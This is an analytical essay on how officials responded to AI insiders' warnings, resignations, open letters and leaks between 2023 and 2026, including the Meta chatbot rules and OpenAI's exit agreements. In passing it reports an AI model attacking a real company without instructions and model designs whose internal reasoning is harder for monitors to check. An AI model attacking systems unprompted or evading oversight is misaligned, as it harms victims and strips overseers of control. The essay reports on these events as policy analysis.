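All five cases are famous, and that makes documents look more effective than they are. Suppose people give 100 warnings with documents and 900 without, and one in ten of each changes regulation. Documents make no difference, and there are 10 documented successes and 90 undocumented ones. Journalists and historians can quote a memo, but they may have little to write about when a quiet conversation persuades an official. If they make 8 of the 10 documented successes famous and only 4 of the 90 undocumented ones, two thirds of the famous cases involve documents.

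Comparing an undocumented warning with a later documented one adds a further bias. If officials had acted on Tennant's complaints in the 1990s, Bilott would probably never have gone through DuPont's files, and nobody would now cite the case. The comparison leaves out warnings that worked the first time, so almost all the undocumented warnings in it are ones that failed. The later warning may also benefit from concern that has already built up. By the time Haugen spoke, parents and politicians had been worrying about social media for years, and some of the officials who responded to her might have acted soon anyway. Timing can also work against documents that arrive too late to matter, as when Boeing employees' scathing messages about the 737 MAX became public months after regulators had grounded it.

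Documents that fail to bring about tighter regulation are easy to forget, and Mark Klein is far less well known than Edward Snowden. Klein, a retired AT&T technician, came forward in 2006 with genuine company papers describing a secret room in San Francisco where AT&T copied internet traffic for the NSA. The papers supported a lawsuit that survived its first challenge in court. Congress responded in 2008 with a law that gave the telephone companies retroactive immunity, and a judge dismissed the case the next year.

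Undocumented warnings also fail and are forgotten. Three General Electric engineers resigned in 1976 and told Congress that nuclear power was too dangerous to continue, and few people outside the industry now remember them. A fair test would need a list of every warning that officials received, including those they ignored, and would need to show which ones came with records. Such a list might be long. The journalist Sharon Lerner reported in 2021 that companies had sent EPA at least 1,240 reports of substantial risks from chemicals since the start of 2019, under the same reporting duty that DuPont was caught breaching. These were company records that reached the right regulator under an existing law, and EPA had posted only one on its public website.

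## What resignations, open letters and extinction estimates achieved from 2023 to 2026

Hardly any of the insiders who warned of a catastrophe from AI between 2023 and 2026 published records to support the warning. Most of them still got an answer, sometimes within a day, which suggests that expressed concern can move officials even without records. But the answer was nearly always a statement, a letter or a proposed bill.

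### The warnings of 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence to the European Parliament, a level one response. In October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, a level four response.

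The statement may have contributed to the order, but the White House had called in the companies' chief executives weeks before it appeared. One of Biden's aides also told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI had added to the president's worries. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future superhuman systems. He resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Two months later, five senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would keep its promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety research. Leike's complaint was specific enough to suggest that question, but the letter still counts as level one because no subpoena backed it.

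The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 may have achieved more. Its thirteen signers, eleven of them from OpenAI, wanted companies to let employees raise concerns about AI without retaliation. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, so the letter may have helped bring about a level four response, though nobody has established the link. The signers' request burdened the companies much less than a limit on their models would have.

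Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped organise the letter, had risked losing shares worth about $1.7 million by refusing to promise not to criticise OpenAI. He accused the company of "recklessly racing to be the first" to build human-level AI, as quoted in TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble*. He also told the New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. No official seems to have acted on that number. Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, but this counts as level one at most.

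In September 2024 a Senate subcommittee heard testimony from former insiders, including Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board, and William Saunders, who had been a researcher there. Saunders testified that for long periods hundreds of the company's engineers could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models. That claim, unlike an extinction estimate, could be checked against the company's security records. On a generous reading the hearing was level two, because senators formally questioned witnesses, although a hearing is not in itself a demand for records. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, were still asking for a vote on their AI bill two years later.

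That same month more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. The legislature had already passed the bill, so the group needed to persuade only Newsom, but he vetoed it.

Expressed concern got some attention from Congress in 2024, when five senators wrote a letter and a subcommittee held a hearing, but it did not lead to federal law. The News International is therefore only partly right that Congress ignored Leike, Hinton and the other insiders who spoke out before Coxon.

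### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

In late July 2026, days after news of the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* reported more than 1,100 signers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and elsewhere. A day after publication, Fortune counted more than 1,200. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

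The petition asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. It didn't ask for a pause. In its reply, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI accepted that the world might at some point need to slow AI development.

An employee risks little by signing such a petition when the chief executive has signed it too. Executives also have mixed motives. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that would accept a slower pace but would fall behind if they slowed down alone. Such a company could sincerely want a rule that binds everyone, but a company that is ahead might also like a rule that keeps its rivals behind. From the signatures, an official could reasonably conclude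 that the companies would tolerate regulation, but would not learn much about how dangerous their models are.

The SAFE AI Act's clause on limiting the pace of capability gains is the closest thing to an official answer to the petition. Even if the petition inspired that clause, the Act is a discussion draft, which is still a level one response.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on the early stages of training models, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood it but felt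 they had to win the race because nobody else would be as careful.

He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Several outlets mention three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, which could suggest that he knew Anthropic well, but he must have spent most of that time at OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he worried that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. An investigator who read the letter would therefore have found no particular act to look into.

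Reports of the post's reach also differ. The Associated Press story in ABC13 Houston's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that it reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios reported 115 million views on 9 September, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 150 million a day later. These figures are consistent with a single count that kept rising. But X counts views, and one person can add several, so probably well under 100 million people saw the post on the first night.

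Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, backed Coxon within about a day and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a plan to get AI far more capable than humans to reliably do what people want.

Other researchers backed Coxon. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, also saw a meaningful risk.

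Researchers had given numbers like Hubinger's before. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical answer was a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. But officials hadn't heard a senior employee give such a number while saying that his own employer lacked a plan.

Some sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are. The suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. It fits Hubinger's estimate better than his remark about the missing plan, which could put investors off. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, which a crackdown on AI would probably have made less valuable. These are good reasons to think that both men were sincere, but they don't show that either was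 right.

### The reaction in Congress

Within three days dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, and Reuters, in BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), recorded who wanted what:

- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
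- Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted his existing bill to make developers build in a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut an AI system down.
- Representative Nathaniel Moran, Lieu's Republican co-sponsor, wanted "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" that would still let AI flourish.
- Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI.
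- Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a select committee with members from both parties.
- Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks".

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence and that the European Commission wanted global rules for AI.

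All of this was level one, and much of it repeated older proposals. Lieu and Moran had already introduced their bill, and Sanders had wanted a pause for some time. Coxon's post gave them an audience, which is useful to a legislator with a stalled bill, but it probably didn't change their minds.

Cruz more plausibly changed his mind. He had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI and had lost a Senate vote on it by 99 to 1. After Coxon's post, he called the risk "scary as hell". The News International reported on 12 September that he was co-sponsoring a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, under which regulators could demand safety tests and block models that pose a catastrophic risk.

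This would be the letter's most impressive effect, but there are reasons for caution. Senators seldom agree on a bill in four days, so they had probably begun working on any such agreement before Coxon resigned. A national law could also serve Cruz's earlier aim if it overrode state laws. The three major proposals on frontier AI in early December did not include a bill backed by Cruz and Thune.

House leaders, who decide what the chamber votes on, did very little. The House was due to sit for only four more days before the November election and then take a six-week recess. Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a vote on a narrow bill about data centres and gave no sign of planning anything broader. Many Democrats talked about AI as something to take up in 2027 if they won a majority.

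Some members thought the warning was mistaken. The senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who bring such extreme predictions to Capitol Hill usually damage their own credibility. In the terms of the worked example, this lawmaker gave the warning a likelihood ratio of one or less. Someone who has heard many failed predictions of doom might reasonably do that. But most of the predictions about AI concerned the following decade, so nobody could yet say whether they had failed.

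The same lawmaker nevertheless supported a select committee on AI, arguing that its members could learn the subject so that other committees' staff didn't have to. An official can dismiss an extinction estimate and still favour a formal step that people who believe the estimate also want, so it is hard to judge a warning's effect from the positions officials take afterwards.

### President Trump's reply

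On 10 September reporters asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He was concerned instead about losing the AI race to China, which he thought the United States led by about a year.

Trump's language hardened over the next few days. On 13 September he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, as CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) reported. By the next day he was calling the concerns part of a "sick conspiracy", according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* (2026). He also called fear of extinction a hoax and attacked Amodei for wanting to slow down, according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls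 fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026).

If Trump believed that the researchers and Amodei would call for a slowdown regardless of the facts, another such call told him nothing new about the risk. A documentary record might have been harder to dismiss, though he could have disputed what it meant. His stated objection was also partly strategic. A president who thinks China will build dangerous AI anyway could accept Hubinger's 10% estimate and still refuse to slow down.

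About three weeks later the White House was setting up a task force to examine the risks of AI within 120 days while keeping America's lead, according to *Another senior figure leaves OpenAI and warns* in Globes (Weizberg, 2026). This is arguably level two, although a general study of risk is much weaker than an investigation of a company. Coxon can't take all the credit, since OpenAI had announced six more cases of worrying AI behaviour on 17 September. The task force's deadline falls in early 2027, and its brief, as Weizberg describes it, doesn't commit the president to act on its findings.

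### Robinson's essay and the months to December

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in early October and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He had led transparency work on the safety team. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *A resignation letter from an OpenAI veteran* (2026), he had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve major model releases. He therefore probably knew the company's records better than most people outside its leadership.

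Robinson's essay was about OpenAI's culture. He wrote that the company's approach of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He thought the failures were growing as the models became more capable, and he gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example. He wanted AI companies to be run more like nuclear power plants, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

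Robinson's reasoning is easier to assess than an extinction estimate. Anyone can ask whether trial and error suits a technology whose worst failures might be irreversible, and the break-in was public knowledge. But an official would find it hard to act on the claim that "the culture is broken", because no law requires a good culture. In its article, Ifeng called for real evidence that AI development needs to slow down instead of yet another resignation letter. The essay does not seem to have prompted a rush of statements like the one in September, though the House was in recess by then.

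Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, invited Coxon to testify on 5 October at a hearing on a package of AI bills, alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Like the 2024 Senate hearing, this counts as level two on a generous reading. A city can regulate how businesses and its own agencies use AI, but it has little power over how a company in San Francisco trains a model.

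By 4 December, the warnings had still not led to anything above level one in Congress. One of the three major proposals on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, dates from July, before Coxon resigned. The pause that Sanders and Casar had promised was not among the three. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce these proposals.

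The state laws in New York and Illinois aren't evidence that Coxon's letter had an effect either, since both governors had signed them by July. Officials took stronger steps that autumn, but Senator Hawley's inquiry and California's November lawsuit against OpenAI were both about the Hugging Face break-in, which Coxon had nothing to do with.

### Why Coxon's warning travelled further

Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, from February 2026, drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Coxon's drew roughly 150 times as many as Sharma's in about the same time, although he was less senior than both and his message was much the same as Leike's.

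Comparing it with other prominent warnings shows how many things had changed at once:

| Warning | Said plainly that AI could cause extinction | Senior current staff agreed publicly | Speaker gave up or risked shares | Came after the July break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
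| Coxon, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only Coxon's warning had all four features, so the table can't show which of them mattered. The order of events helps a little.

The forfeited shares are the least convincing explanation for the post's reach. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, but the post already had more than 115 million views when Axios reported this. Kokotajlo had put far more money at risk two years earlier and reached fewer people. The sacrifice may have mattered afterwards, in answering anyone who called the resignation a marketing stunt. When Robinson resigned, some commenters cared enough about money to demand that everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience disclose how many shares they have sold.

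The endorsements probably had more effect, at least on officials and journalists. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found them more shocking than the resignation itself, and Reuters presented the lawmakers' alarm as a reaction to two researchers. The endorsements also confirmed a part of the warning that outsiders could check. Coxon's most quoted sentence was about what the people building AI believe, and those people could say whether he was right, whereas nobody can verify that AI will kill everyone. Once Hubinger, Marks and Benton had confirmed what he said, a company spokesman could hardly dismiss Coxon as a lone eccentric.

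The endorsements can't be the whole explanation. The heads of three leading companies had signed the 2023 statement, and Amodei had signed the July petition, but neither had a comparable effect. The post was also already spreading quickly when Hubinger replied to it.

Plain wording seems to have been necessary but not enough. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", with a footnote about a "poly-crisis" and a book that Gizmodo found baffling. "Pace the frontier of automated AI development" means little to most voters, while "It could kill us all by the end of the decade" needs no explanation. The 2023 statement was just as clear, but it did not alarm Congress in the same way.

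The break-in gave frightened readers a real incident to cite. When Sharma resigned in February, the idea that an AI model would attack a real company without instructions was still mostly hypothetical. By September it had happened, and Marks cited such incidents in support of Coxon. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra five days before the post, amid talk of a "generational leap", and its chief scientist had warned that no company could responsibly keep going at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The July petition came much sooner after the break-in but spread much less, so the break-in probably mattered mainly in combination with a warning that people could understand.

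The election made level one responses more likely and a binding rule less likely, at least in 2026. Coxon posted eight weeks before Americans voted, when AI companies were already unpopular for a different reason. Lichtenberg cites a survey in which 64% of respondents opposed building data centres rapidly and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Candidates therefore had little to lose by sounding alarmed about AI. But House members went home for six weeks because of the election, just when they would have had to turn their alarm into a bill.

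Luck may explain a good part of the rest. Lichtenberg describes an *availability cascade*, identified by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. A small early advantage, such as a few popular accounts sharing a post in its first hour, can decide which of several similar warnings takes off. True and false claims can both spread this way. An official could learn from 150 million views that many voters were paying attention, but not that Coxon's warning was better founded than Leike's.

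## What leaked memos and internal policies achieved

Two leaks each led an AI company to withdraw a written policy within days, which few resignations have done. The May 2024 leak concerned the contracts that kept former OpenAI employees quiet, and the August 2025 leak concerned what Meta let its chatbots say to children. Officials responded much more strongly to the Meta leak, but this may have been more because it involved children than because the evidence was a document.

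### OpenAI's exit agreements

Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned in the same week of May 2024. On 17 May the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that she had seen the agreement OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It forbade them from ever criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. According to the passage Willison (2024) quotes on his blog, anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement after signing, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned.

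Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the next day. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as writing that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening". He also offered to help any former employee worried about an old agreement.

On 22 May Vox published some of the documents. One, dated 10 April 2023, set up the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity and gave it almost unlimited power over employees' shares. Altman had signed it, according to Business Insider. A termination letter signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested shares. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* says the signatures suggest that Altman did know. They prove only that he had the chance to know, since executives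 often sign long legal papers without reading every clause, but his denial was much less convincing once people could see his signature.

OpenAI then said it was contacting former employees to release them from the ban on criticism and to confirm that it wouldn't cancel their equity. The order of events gives a rough idea of what the documents added. Piper's description of the agreement led OpenAI to apologize and offer help to anyone who asked, but the company approached former employees itself only after the documents came out. Five days of bad publicity might have prompted this outreach even without the documents, though, and the resignations had already drawn journalists' attention to OpenAI.

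OpenAI was vaguer about Leike's complaint that his team lacked computing power than about its exit agreements. The five senators who wrote to the company that July asked about both. OpenAI replied that it had cancelled the ban on criticism. It also said that the fifth of its computing power it had promised was for safety work across the whole company, although its original promise in 2023 had been about controlling superintelligent AI. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check what it counts as safety work, whereas former employees can check their own contracts.

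The exit agreements also gave whistleblowers grounds to complain to a regulator. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that a group of them had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose rules forbid companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations. The complaint alleged that OpenAI had made employees waive their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The SEC had already fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 in 2023 for making departing employees waive such rewards. There was no obvious regulator for Leike's complaint, because a company that breaks a promise about computing power doesn't necessarily break a law.

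Senator Chuck Grassley followed up by asking OpenAI for proof that it had changed its agreements. A complaint is a request to officials, so it does not count as a response from them, and no public penalty is known to have followed. Disclosure of the exit agreements therefore led OpenAI to change its conduct quickly, but the official response did not rise above level one, the same level that Leike's resignation reached.

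### Meta's chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", the rules Meta's staff and contractors followed when building and training chatbots. *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the Reuters story as carried by Global News, explains that the rules defined acceptable rather than ideal behaviour. They allowed a chatbot to praise a child's looks in romantic language, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to invent stories about public figures if a disclaimer said the stories were false.

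Questions that Reuters sent earlier that month had led Meta to remove the passages about romance with children before the story appeared, and therefore before any official had reacted. A spokesman called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, but the company's lawyers and chief ethicist had approved them. Meta had not revised some other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to share the updated rules.

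Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired a Senate subcommittee on crime, opened an inquiry the next day. His letter, Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, gave Meta until 19 September to hand over every draft and final version of the rules, which he identified by title. He also asked for:

- a list of the products that the rules covered;
- safety reviews, incident logs and reports from staff who had tried to make the chatbots misbehave;
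- drafts of what Meta had told regulators, advertisers and the public about protecting minors;
- records that would establish who had changed the rules, when and why.

Hawley could hardly have based such a precise request on a general warning about chatbots. Other senators used the rules to support their own demands. Senator Ed Markey again urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, this time quoting the rules. In a letter, the Office of Senator Schatz (2025) asked which people or teams had to approve such policies.

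On 25 August the attorneys general of 42 states and two territories wrote to 13 AI companies, according to Quartz. Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, who led the group, said that a company can fix an algorithm that goes wrong, but that managers adopting "guidelines that affirmatively authorize grooming" is another matter (Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025)). In the letter, the attorneys general warned companies that they would answer for "knowingly" harming children.

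Skrmetti's distinction probably best explains what the document added. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers. 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* notes that the attorneys general also cited that reporting. Meta could have blamed such conversations on a malfunction, but it could not use that explanation for written rules that its lawyers had approved.

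The leak's part in the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is less clear, because the FTC might well have acted without the Meta document. On 11 September it ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit the chatbots' effects on children. The orders were for a general study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, according to Lennett (2025), in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. They also went to companies whose rules had not leaked, such as Snap and Character Technologies. Two weeks earlier, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, had sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

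A leaked document had prompted Senator Hawley's inquiry, but testimony from bereaved parents, who had no internal documents from the companies, helped widen it. Several parents testified to his subcommittee on 16 September. Two days later he demanded records from Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap as well as Meta, citing the parents' testimony as a reason, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

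In October Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and make companies criminally liable for some of the harm their chatbots do to children. Medill (2026) describes the bill as a response to cases in which chatbots had groomed children and driven them to suicide, and doesn't attribute it to Meta's rules. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, with parents present (Office of Senator Hawley, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

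### What had come of the Meta leak by late 2026

Congress still had not passed a law on children and chatbots. In July 2026 Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed another bill, which would ban romantic chatbot conversations with children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). In August a Senate committee approved four bills on chatbots and addictive design, but they conflicted with a package the House had already passed (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). In the autumn nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to do more to protect minors online (Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*).

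States moved faster, and by August 2026 their legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). California enacted SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025, two months after the leak. But its sponsor had introduced it in January 2025, so the leak can at most have helped it pass. Ambrose warns that many of the bills copy measures that failed on social media, such as blanket bans.

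Hawley's inquiry hasn't produced a public account of who approved the rules and why. In March 2026, Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) complained that Meta hadn't fully answered the Senate's document requests in related inquiries. Knowing a document's title makes it easier to request, but doesn't guarantee that a company will hand over the drafts.

The FTC's study had not led to any known case against Meta over the rules. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on 30 September 2026 that the agency had opened a broader investigation of AI safety. That investigation doesn't appear to have grown out of the Meta leak. Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns* cites a New York Post report that it had been under way for months, so it probably didn't come from Jacob Coxon's resignation three weeks before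 the ABC News report either.

The clearest changes after Meta's chatbot rules leaked came from Meta itself, which overhauled its policies on teenagers and chatbots. In October 2026 it was also extending parental supervision to its AI app, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's $17 billion settlement with the states is weaker evidence of the leak's effect, because the states had sued two years before the rules came out, and the terms that the California Attorney General listed concern Facebook and Instagram and don't mention chatbots.

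### Leaks about catastrophic risk

Insiders have also described practices that could make a catastrophe more likely, and officials have done much less about them. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Testers said they had found some dangerous capabilities in an earlier model only after two months of a six-month test. A test of a few days might well have missed them. OpenAI had also run some tests on earlier versions of its models than the ones it released.

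AIWI lists "congressional scrutiny" among the story's consequences but doesn't name a member of Congress or give a date. AIWI also credits the story with reshaping the debate about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published a new version of the framework within a week of the story, but it had probably prepared most of it beforehand, since a company is unlikely to write and approve a new framework in a few days.

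A leaked testing schedule would have made the Financial Times story harder to dispute, but it might not have achieved much else. OpenAI defended the shorter tests by saying that automation had made them more efficient, and a schedule can't show whether a shorter test is worse. In April 2025, no American law set a minimum testing period or required a company to follow its own safety framework, and no one could identify a person whom the shorter tests had harmed.

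In 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported on model designs that would make AI systems harder to monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and staff or another AI system can check it for signs of deception. A model that does more of its reasoning in internal numbers leaves less text to check. The report doesn't seem to have prompted a formal inquiry.

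Anyone could see the problem with the sentence in Meta's rules allowing romantic conversations with children. But an official would struggle to say what a company had done wrong by choosing a model design without readable reasoning. Researchers disagree about how faithfully written reasoning reflects what a model is doing, so it is hard to say how much safety would be lost without it.

### AIWI's list of anonymous disclosures

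AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, has compiled the most convenient list for comparing such leaks. It tracked 30 "selected" anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026 and classed 16 as related to AI safety. AIWI says in its newsletter that it reviewed more than 70 cases before publishing those 16 and six with named whistleblowers. It used public sources such as news reports and congressional records, and didn't ask the companies to corroborate anything. It doesn't explain how it selected the 30.

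The "AI safety" category is broad enough to include delays to OpenAI's data centres and the departure of half of xAI's founders. One case, about OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profit critics, relied largely on people who gave their names. The newsletter also contains small errors, attributing six of the 16 cases to OpenAI and five to xAI when the list has seven and six.

AIWI exists to support whistleblowers, so it has some reason to credit them generously, and its claims about consequences need checking against dates. It credits two different stories with the French action against xAI. It says a Business Insider story of September 2025, based on interviews with more than 30 workers, triggered a criminal investigation in France. It also credits a Washington Post story of 2 February 2026, which it says appeared days before the police raid.

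In January 2025, eight months before the Business Insider story, Paris prosecutors opened an investigation into X, the social network that xAI acquired. They later widened it to cover Grok, xAI's chatbot. Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026, a day after the Post's story. Neither story can have started the investigation, and the Post's story can hardly have prompted the search. The documents might still have helped prosecutors afterwards.

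The dates also fit poorly in a case from July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. AIWI says disclosures by anonymous xAI employees led Turkey to block Grok and led Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, to resign. Both events happened on 9 July, the day after the worst of the posts, which anybody could see without a leak. AIWI also mentions inquiries by members of Congress, but one of the disclosed documents was a letter from xAI's lawyers to lawmakers, presumably answering questions the lawmakers had already asked.

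These dates weaken the crude comparison that AIWI's list allows. Three document cases preceded a formal inquiry or something stronger, but two of them concern xAI. In those two, officials were reacting to public posts or continuing an investigation already open. Meta's chatbot rules are the only case on the list in which a leaked document plausibly prompted a formal inquiry.

### The document or the harm

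The strongest responses all involved children, which raises the possibility that the harm mattered more than the document. Sorting the main cases by both features makes the comparison easier:

| | With an internal document | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to children | Meta's chatbot rules: Senate inquiry the next day, letter from 44 attorneys general | Parents' testimony: Senate inquiry widened to four more companies |
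| Other subjects | OpenAI's exit agreements: letters from senators. OpenAI's memo on job-loss research: no official response in AIWI's list | Shortened safety testing: unspecified scrutiny in Congress |

Officials took stronger action when children were involved, whether or not they had documentary evidence. The table contains only a few cases, but there are good reasons to expect this pattern. Consumer protection and children's privacy laws already applied to chatbots. Parents could testify about what had happened to their own children, and politicians in both parties wanted to help them. At the committee vote on the GUARD Act, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, called the issue "a matter of life or death" and thanked the parents, according to his office.

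The document still seems to have had some effect of its own. The Wall Street Journal's reporting and Markey's earlier appeals concerned much the same danger to children, but Hawley opened his inquiry only after the rules came out. The leak gave him a document to request and gave the attorneys general evidence that Meta had made a deliberate choice. Officials' level of concern plausibly depended on the harm itself, but the document affected how quickly they acted and whom they could blame.

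Both companies may also have given way so quickly because the changes were easy to make. OpenAI gave up a power over former employees' shares that it said it had never used, and Meta deleted some passages from a rulebook. Neither had to delay a product. A company that restored months of safety testing, or abandoned a more efficient model design, would lose time to its rivals, so companies would probably resist pressure from leaks on those subjects much more strongly.

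No case in the table combines an internal document with a catastrophic risk. OpenAI staff emails published in September 2026 come closer, but they concern the Hugging Face break-in, which had already happened. Without such a case, it is hard to know whether officials ignored the testing story because it lacked documents or because nobody had been hurt.

The law may partly explain why such documents seldom leak. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that a California whistleblower statute doesn't protect people who disclose a serious public safety risk unless the risk involves a violation of existing law. An employee who leaked rules on romantic chats with children could plausibly argue that the rules showed illegal conduct. The claim to protection would have been much weaker for a memo about a model that is hard to monitor, at least until SB 53 protected some staff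 who report catastrophic risks.

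## Whether evaluation results move officials

Leaked memos about catastrophic risk are rare, but companies and government testers openly publish alarming evaluation results. In 2026 officials responded to some of these results within days, and twice they held up the release of a model after judging it too capable. They acted mostly on the danger of hacking, and much of their response was advice to the likely victims.

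### One result in detail

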